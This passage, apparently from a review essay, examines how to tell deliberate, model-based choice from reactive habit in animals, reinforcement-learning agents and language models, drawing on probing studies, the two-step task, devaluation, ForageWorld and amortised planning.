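| Best action | $\pi^*(s_1)=\pi^*(s_2)$ | Next object to handle, and in which direction it lies |

Here $Q^*$ is the Q-value when all later actions are the best possible, and $\pi^*(s)$ is the best action in state $s$. The containers' names belong to none of the three, because they don't affect the dynamics or the reward.

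The distinction also raises the question of whether Othello-GPT keeps the whole board state or only what it needs to predict legal moves. The full set of legal moves in Othello reveals most of the board, so a network that did one would look much like a network that did the other, whereas the two would differ in the container task.

Li, Cao and Cheung trained small nonlinear probes on the activations from which a model predicts its next action, and scored each probe by $(F_1-\beta)/(1-\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the score of random guessing. Given only examples in the prompt, Llama2-13b solved 3% of tasks, and probes recovered little information of any kind from its activations. After further training on the task, it solved 88%. In the models trained this way, probes recovered the next object and its direction well, and the reachable objects and remaining containers moderately to well, but little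 about which object was in which container. Training on the task improved the scores for the next direction, the agent's location and the containers still to visit by about 40 to 70 points, but improved those for container names and contents by less than 5.

The reachable objects are affordances, since the agent can pick up an object only from the container beside it. The containers still to visit are subgoals, some of them several moves away. This is rare evidence that a network represents both affordances and subgoals, but it comes only from probes. Nobody edited the model's representation of a subgoal to see whether the model would go to a different container, and in Sokoban such edits rarely worked.

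Li, Cao and Cheung conclude that capable models favour goal-oriented descriptions and leave out the dynamics, but one of their own checks narrows this conclusion. Probes could recover the objects' locations almost perfectly, with scores of 93 to 96, at the tokens that name the objects. The model therefore still has this information, even though it is missing from the position where the model chooses an action. A transformer can attend to the earlier tokens whenever it needs them, so it doesn't need to copy every location to that position.

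A further experiment made a previously irrelevant property matter for the task, and models trained on the changed task began to encode it. Training on inefficient action sequences, which might have taught models more about what actions do in general, didn't necessarily improve how well they encoded the dynamics.

A language model may represent information without using it in its predictions. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) cites two findings about structures first introduced to a model in its prompt. Park and colleagues (2025) showed that with enough context, a model's activations suddenly reorganise to reflect such a structure. Lepori and colleagues (2026) argued that the model may still be unable to use this representation to predict what comes next.

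## Behavioural tests of deliberate and reactive choice

Psychologists have long had to tell deliberate choice from reaction without seeing the computation behind it. They distinguish goal-directed choice, which depends on the outcome someone expects from an action, from habit, which repeats actions that were rewarded before. Their tests use only behaviour, so researchers can also apply them to networks whose activations are hard to interpret.

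### Devaluing an outcome

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, call outcome devaluation the traditional gold standard. A rat learns to press a left lever for pellets of one flavour and a right lever for pellets of another. The experimenter then makes the rat dislike one flavour, for example by pairing it with illness away from the levers. When the rat returns to the levers, it gets no pellets, so it can't learn by trial that one lever now leads to something unpleasant. A rat that predicts which pellet each lever delivers will prefer the lever for the flavour it still likes, while a rat that has stored only how rewarding each lever used to be will press both equally. The second lever is a control, because illness or missing pellets might make a rat press less in general.

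Animals tend to pass this test at first but can fail it after long training. When they fail, the lever press looks the same as before but no longer depends on the expected pellet.

### The two-step task

Devaluation provides only one test. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task that provides a similar test on every trial. A person first chooses between actions A and B. Action A leads to state $a$ 70% of the time and to state $b$ 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. In each state the person chooses again and may win money, with chances that drift slowly. The example below leaves out the second choice without changing the logic.

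Suppose two learners value everything at 0.5 and move a value 40% of the way towards each new result. They choose A, land in $b$ by the rare transition and win a coin, which counts as 1. The model-free learner credits the action, so the value of A rises to $0.5 + 0.4(1-0.5) = 0.7$ while B stays at 0.5. It will probably choose A again. The model-based learner credits state $b$, whose value rises to 0.7, and works out what each action is now worth:

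$$A:\ 0.7\times 0.5 + 0.3\times 0.7 = 0.56, \qquad B:\ 0.3\times 0.5 + 0.7\times 0.7 = 0.64.$$

It will probably switch to B, the action it didn't take, because B usually leads to the state with the coin. The same arithmetic gives the other cases:

| After choosing A | Model-free values of A and B | Next choice | Model-based values of A and B | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, coin | 0.70, 0.50 | A | 0.64, 0.56 | A |
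| Rare transition, coin | 0.70, 0.50 | A | 0.56, 0.64 | B |
| Common transition, no coin | 0.30, 0.50 | B | 0.36, 0.44 | B |
| Rare transition, no coin | 0.30, 0.50 | B | 0.44, 0.36 | A |

Daw and colleagues tested 17 people, whose choices showed both model-free and model-based learning. A reward made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. When the researchers fitted a mixture of the two learners to each person's choices, the median weight was 61% model-free and 39% model-based.

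Planning has little advantage over model-free learning in this task. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, the best model-based learner won on 55.7% of trials and the best model-free learner on 55.8%, compared with 50% for random choices. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also finds no advantage from planning in simulations.

### Habits that look like plans

To make planning worthwhile, Akam and colleagues simulated a simpler version of the task with no second choice. Each first choice leads to one state 80% of the time and to the other 20% of the time. One state gives a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and the two states swap these probabilities from time to time. The model-based learner now earned a reward on 64.9% of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4%.

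But the change introduced a confound. The plain model-free learner, which ignores transitions, now also repeated its choice more often after rewarded common transitions than after rewarded rare ones. When it strongly prefers the better action, it usually takes and repeats that action, which also produces more rewarded common transitions. Repeated choices and rewarded common transitions are therefore correlated without one causing the other. The analysis can correct for this by including whether each choice was the better one.

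A second problem remains after the correction. A rule with four entries can reproduce every model-based choice in the table above without evaluating any action by its consequences: after a coin in $a$, choose A; after a coin in $b$, choose B; after no coin in $a$, choose B; after no coin in $b$, choose A. An ordinary model-free learner can learn this rule if it treats the last trial's result as part of its present situation. Looking further back distinguishes the rule from model-based learning, because the rule's choices depend only on the most recent trial, whereas a model-based learner's choices reflect many earlier trials.

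A better version keeps a running estimate of which state currently pays more. If the estimate starts at 50%, one coin in $b$ raises the probability that $b$ is the better state to 80%, and a second coin raises it to 94% (ignoring the small chance of a swap in between). The agent then follows a fixed rule of choosing B if $b$ is probably better. In the simulations it won about as often as the model-based learner, and its choices looked much the same even over many trials. It belongs on the second rung of the ladder from the first section, a reactive policy with a map, because once it has worked out the state, it can choose without planning.

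Akam and colleagues could still tell the two apart by fitting both models to the simulated choices, because the model that generated each set of choices fitted it best. This method works when the candidate models include the right one, but a trained network might use a rule that nobody has thought to include.

#### The same pattern in neural networks

In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which has a memory, with a model-free method and then gave it a version of the task. Each first choice led to one state 75% of the time and to the other 25% of the time. One state gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. The network's choices showed a perfectly model-based pattern, though Wang and colleagues noted that, given Akam and colleagues' work, the pattern could be interpreted in other ways.

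The experiment's set-up makes the reactive interpretation quite likely. The transitions were the same in every episode, and only the more rewarding state changed. A single coin therefore identified that state with 90% certainty, and the network could do well by remembering which state it was and always responding with the same action. The experiment shows that a network can learn a strategy very different from the method that trained it, but it doesn't show that the network looks ahead.

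The same doubt applies to language models. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) ran GPT-3 through 20 rounds of the task per simulation and concluded that it relied on a deliberate, model-based approach. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which examines a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, states that solving the task requires evaluating first-stage actions with an internal representation of the transitions. The agent with the running estimate is a counterexample to that claim. The doubt is weaker for human participants, because experimenters usually explain the transitions to them beforehand and they haven't had thousands of trials to form a habit.

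One remedy is to occasionally swap the common and rare transitions, as in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*. After a swap, B usually leads to $a$, so "coin in $b$, choose B" becomes the wrong rule and simple habits like it fail. But a network trained on many swaps could still estimate which state is more likely to give a coin and which way round the transitions are, and learn a fixed response to each of the four combinations. The first swap a network encounters is therefore the most informative.

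### Foraging in a large world

Laboratory tasks with three states give an agent little to plan. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) introduces ForageWorld, a 96×96 grid in which an agent sees only the 9×11 squares around it. The agent has to sleep, avoid predators, and find cows to eat and lakes to drink from. Eating depletes a patch of cows, so the agent has to leave and come back later. The agents were recurrent networks with 512 units, trained with model-free reinforcement learning.

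In a new arena, trained agents first walked in widening loops around their starting point and later returned to known patches by direct routes. The researchers analysed each agent's choice of patch at the point 50 steps before it ate there. Agents preferred patches with more cows, patches they had visited recently and patches where they had eaten less, and avoided those where they had met predators. A network without memory did much worse.

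Linear decoders could also estimate the agent's position relative to its starting point from its activations, with better-than-chance accuracy for positions up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe this as planning-like behaviour that emerges without an explicit world model.

The evidence for the agents' memory is good, and much stronger than the evidence for their planning. Most importantly, the agents were also trained to report their own position. When the researchers removed this objective, the decoders' accuracy fell to chance and the agents did worse in large arenas, though not in small ones. The designers had therefore trained part of the map into the network, even though they gave it no module for predicting the future.

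Decoding future positions is also limited evidence of planning. The baseline was the agent's average displacement, which a decoder could beat without reading any plan, because the agent's present position helps predict where it will be 100 steps later. An agent at the western edge of the arena, for example, can't go further west. A decoder given the true present position and direction of travel would be a fairer comparison. The choice of patches doesn't establish planning either, since an agent could score each remembered patch for cows and predators and walk to the one with the highest score without predicting what would happen there. Nobody edited an agent's activations to test whether it would set out for a different patch.

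### Replacing search with a single step

We can compare deliberate and reactive choice directly by giving both the same world model. LeWorldModel, described in the section on probing, normally plans by search, scoring 9,000 action sequences per plan with 45,000 runs of its predictor. In *Latent Geometry Beyond Search*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2026) kept LeWorldModel's encoder but replaced the search with a small network that takes the current latent, the goal's latent and the number of steps left, and outputs the next action. They trained the network on recorded episodes. Each example contained two frames some steps apart and the action that followed the first frame, and the second frame served as the goal.

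| Task | Small network | Search |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 100.0% | 84.0% |
| Push-T | 84.2% | 82.5% |
| Cube | 98.7% | 67.0% |
| Reacher | 99.7% | 70.3% |

These are success rates over 200 trials per run. With 50 trials, search had a higher success rate than the small network on Push-T, at 89.3% against 84.7%. The small network chose an action in less than a hundredth of the time search took.

This is amortised planning, and it does more than imitate the search it replaces. The TwoRoom result also supports Maes and colleagues' view that LeWorldModel's search fails there for some reason other than missing information in the latent. Scoring more sequences didn't help much, since no search setting got above 86%.

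However, the two methods also differ in how often they can correct course. The small network receives a new frame after every action, while the search carries out 25 actions before it plans again. In a 50-step episode, the network can therefore correct course 50 times and the search only twice. Frequent correction matters a great deal here. In TwoRoom, the small network's outputs explained only 20% of the variance in the recorded actions, yet it always reached the goal because roughly correct steps add up. Push-T, which involves a long series of contacts, was harder, and success fell from 94% for goals 5 steps away to 70% for goals 50 steps away.

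Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, tested how far the search could be reduced. They ran a smaller search and the full search on the same episodes, and accepted the smaller one if a statistical model gave a high enough probability that success had dropped by no more than a set tolerance. The accepted amounts ranged from 3.3% to 80% of the full search. LeWorldModel needed 80% on Reacher but only 13.3% on the cube task. INTACT, a model with a learned policy that proposes actions before the search refines them, needed 3.3% on three of four tasks. On Reacher, it succeeded in 100% of trials with less search and 85% with the full search, perhaps because a long search finds action sequences that the model rates highly but that work less well in practice.

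On Push-T, INTACT's reduced and full searches both succeeded 96% of the time in development tests, but they produced different actions. So choosing a different action from a full search is poor evidence that an agent doesn't plan.

### Learning when to plan

An agent can also have both modes and choose between them. *When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026) combines a reactive policy, trained on half of the tasks, with an A* planner that uses a perfect model of the environment. A third component learns by reinforcement when to use each. It receives the distance to the goal, its own previous choice, a measure of the reactive policy's uncertainty, and the recent history of all three. The agent loses 1 point for every move and another half point for each planned move. A ten-move plan therefore loses 15 points, while ten reactive moves lose 10 but may make no progress toward the goal.

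On a small version of Sokoban with three boxes, the combined agent's average penalty was 24.3 points per episode, compared with 133.0 for always reacting and 44.7 for the best fixed planning length. The agent reacted in 44% of its decisions and made long plans in the rest. Its penalty rose to 73.9 without the uncertainty measure and to 110.7 without the history. Random disturbances made it plan less, especially over long distances, since a long plan is more likely to go wrong before it ends.

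In another experiment, the reactive policy kept learning from the planner's actions. As the policy improved, the agent called the planner less and less, until it used only the reactive policy. Rats change in a similar way after long training. Someone who watched only the finished agent on familiar levels couldn't tell that its competent box-pushing had once come from a planner.

The component that decides when to plan is itself reactive, because it never computes what a plan would gain. The Sokoban agents that move back and forth before their first push may have learned a similar habit of delaying action to allow more time for planning.

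### Does deliberate choice need alternatives?

People who agree on how these mechanisms work can still disagree about which of them count as deliberate choice. On one view, an agent deliberates only if it compares alternatives when it acts, as the model-based learner does when it compares 0.56 with 0.64. On another, an agent also deliberates if it follows a plan that it computed from predicted consequences and would revise if those consequences changed. Someone who worked out a route this morning and now turns left at a corner without considering alternatives is deliberating on the second view, provided they would turn right on hearing that the road to the left was closed. Interpretations of the Sokoban agent's competing routes differ in much the same way.

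Comparing options is not sufficient for deliberate choice, because the model-free learner also compares two numbers, 0.70 and 0.50. These record past reward, so the comparison does not concern the future. Revision is not sufficient either, because Nguyen and colleagues' small network recomputes its action after every frame but has no plan to revise. Both views also require the choice to depend on predicted consequences.

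Deliberation might also require alternatives, because an agent that never represented another option seems to carry out an action more than choose it. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that deliberation needs a set of options before any judgement of which is best, since otherwise there would be nothing to narrow down. But an agent can instead test plans one at a time against a standard of "good enough", much as the network in the first section gives up "push the box up" for "push it right". Excluding this would also exclude much of what people do when they think something through, so the weaker requirement seems better.

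Both views assume the options are already given. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that dividing the world into options and states is part of what an agent does. Someone planning tomorrow could ask "should I work or relax?" or "should I stay home or go out?", and the question determines which options they compare and so which problem they are solving. The division is coarse because nobody can consider every possible day.

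Aronowitz starts from reinforcement learning, where one might look for an agent's values in the rewards it receives or in the expected values it computes for its actions. She thinks both leave something out. Her example is Masha, who has left the religion she was raised in but still plans lunch by asking whether to have meat or dairy. Masha no longer believes in the rule that separates the two, but she ends up with different meals than she would by asking "spicy or not?" Part of what she used to value survives in how she divides up her options. Aronowitz applies the argument only to agents with limited computing power, not to ideal ones.

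Her account fits the two-step task well. The experimenter describes the task with a starting state and two states that may be rewarded, but the agent with the running estimate divides it into "$a$ is rewarded" and "$b$ is rewarded", which makes the right action obvious. This division already includes what a planner would work out at each choice. In most reinforcement learning experiments the designer fixes the states and actions, but a network with a memory can form its own division, and we may not be able to tell from its behaviour alone which one it uses.

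### Observations that would separate the views

Some experiments would give different results depending on how an agent chooses:

| Change | Reactive rule on a learned state | Single plan, revised when it would fail | Comparison of alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new kind of goal, without retraining | Old behaviour continues | Plan changes | Choice changes |
| First swap of what two actions do, shown to the agent | Old behaviour continues | Plan changes | Choice changes |
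| Edit that makes the current plan's predicted outcome bad | No effect | Plan changes | Choice changes |
| Edit that makes a rejected option's predicted outcome excellent | No effect | No effect | Choice changes |

A test that separates deliberate from reactive choice needs a new kind of goal, not just a new target. Nguyen and colleagues' small network receives its goal as an input, so it can head for a new target immediately without comparing options. Reaching the target while avoiding one corner would be harder, because the network has no input for that restriction.

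Devaluation could be combined with the two-step task to test this. Suppose state $a$ gives apples and state $b$ gives grapes, $b$ is currently more rewarding, and the experimenter makes grapes worthless without letting the agent collect any more. An agent following the rule "if $b$ is probably better, choose B" still chooses B. An agent that predicts which fruit it will get and uses that fruit's current value chooses A. The model-based learner in the worked example would fail because it stores only a single number for each state, with no record of what the reward was. The two-step task tests whether an agent uses the transitions, while devaluation tests whether it represents the outcome itself, and an agent can do either without the other.

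Only the last row of the table separates the two views of deliberation, and it is the hardest to test. The experimenter has to find the predicted outcome of an option that the agent is about to reject, and an agent with a single plan may not contain such a prediction. The experimenter also has to measure each option's score before the network converts the scores into probabilities, to avoid the ambiguity in the chess experiments on alternative lines.
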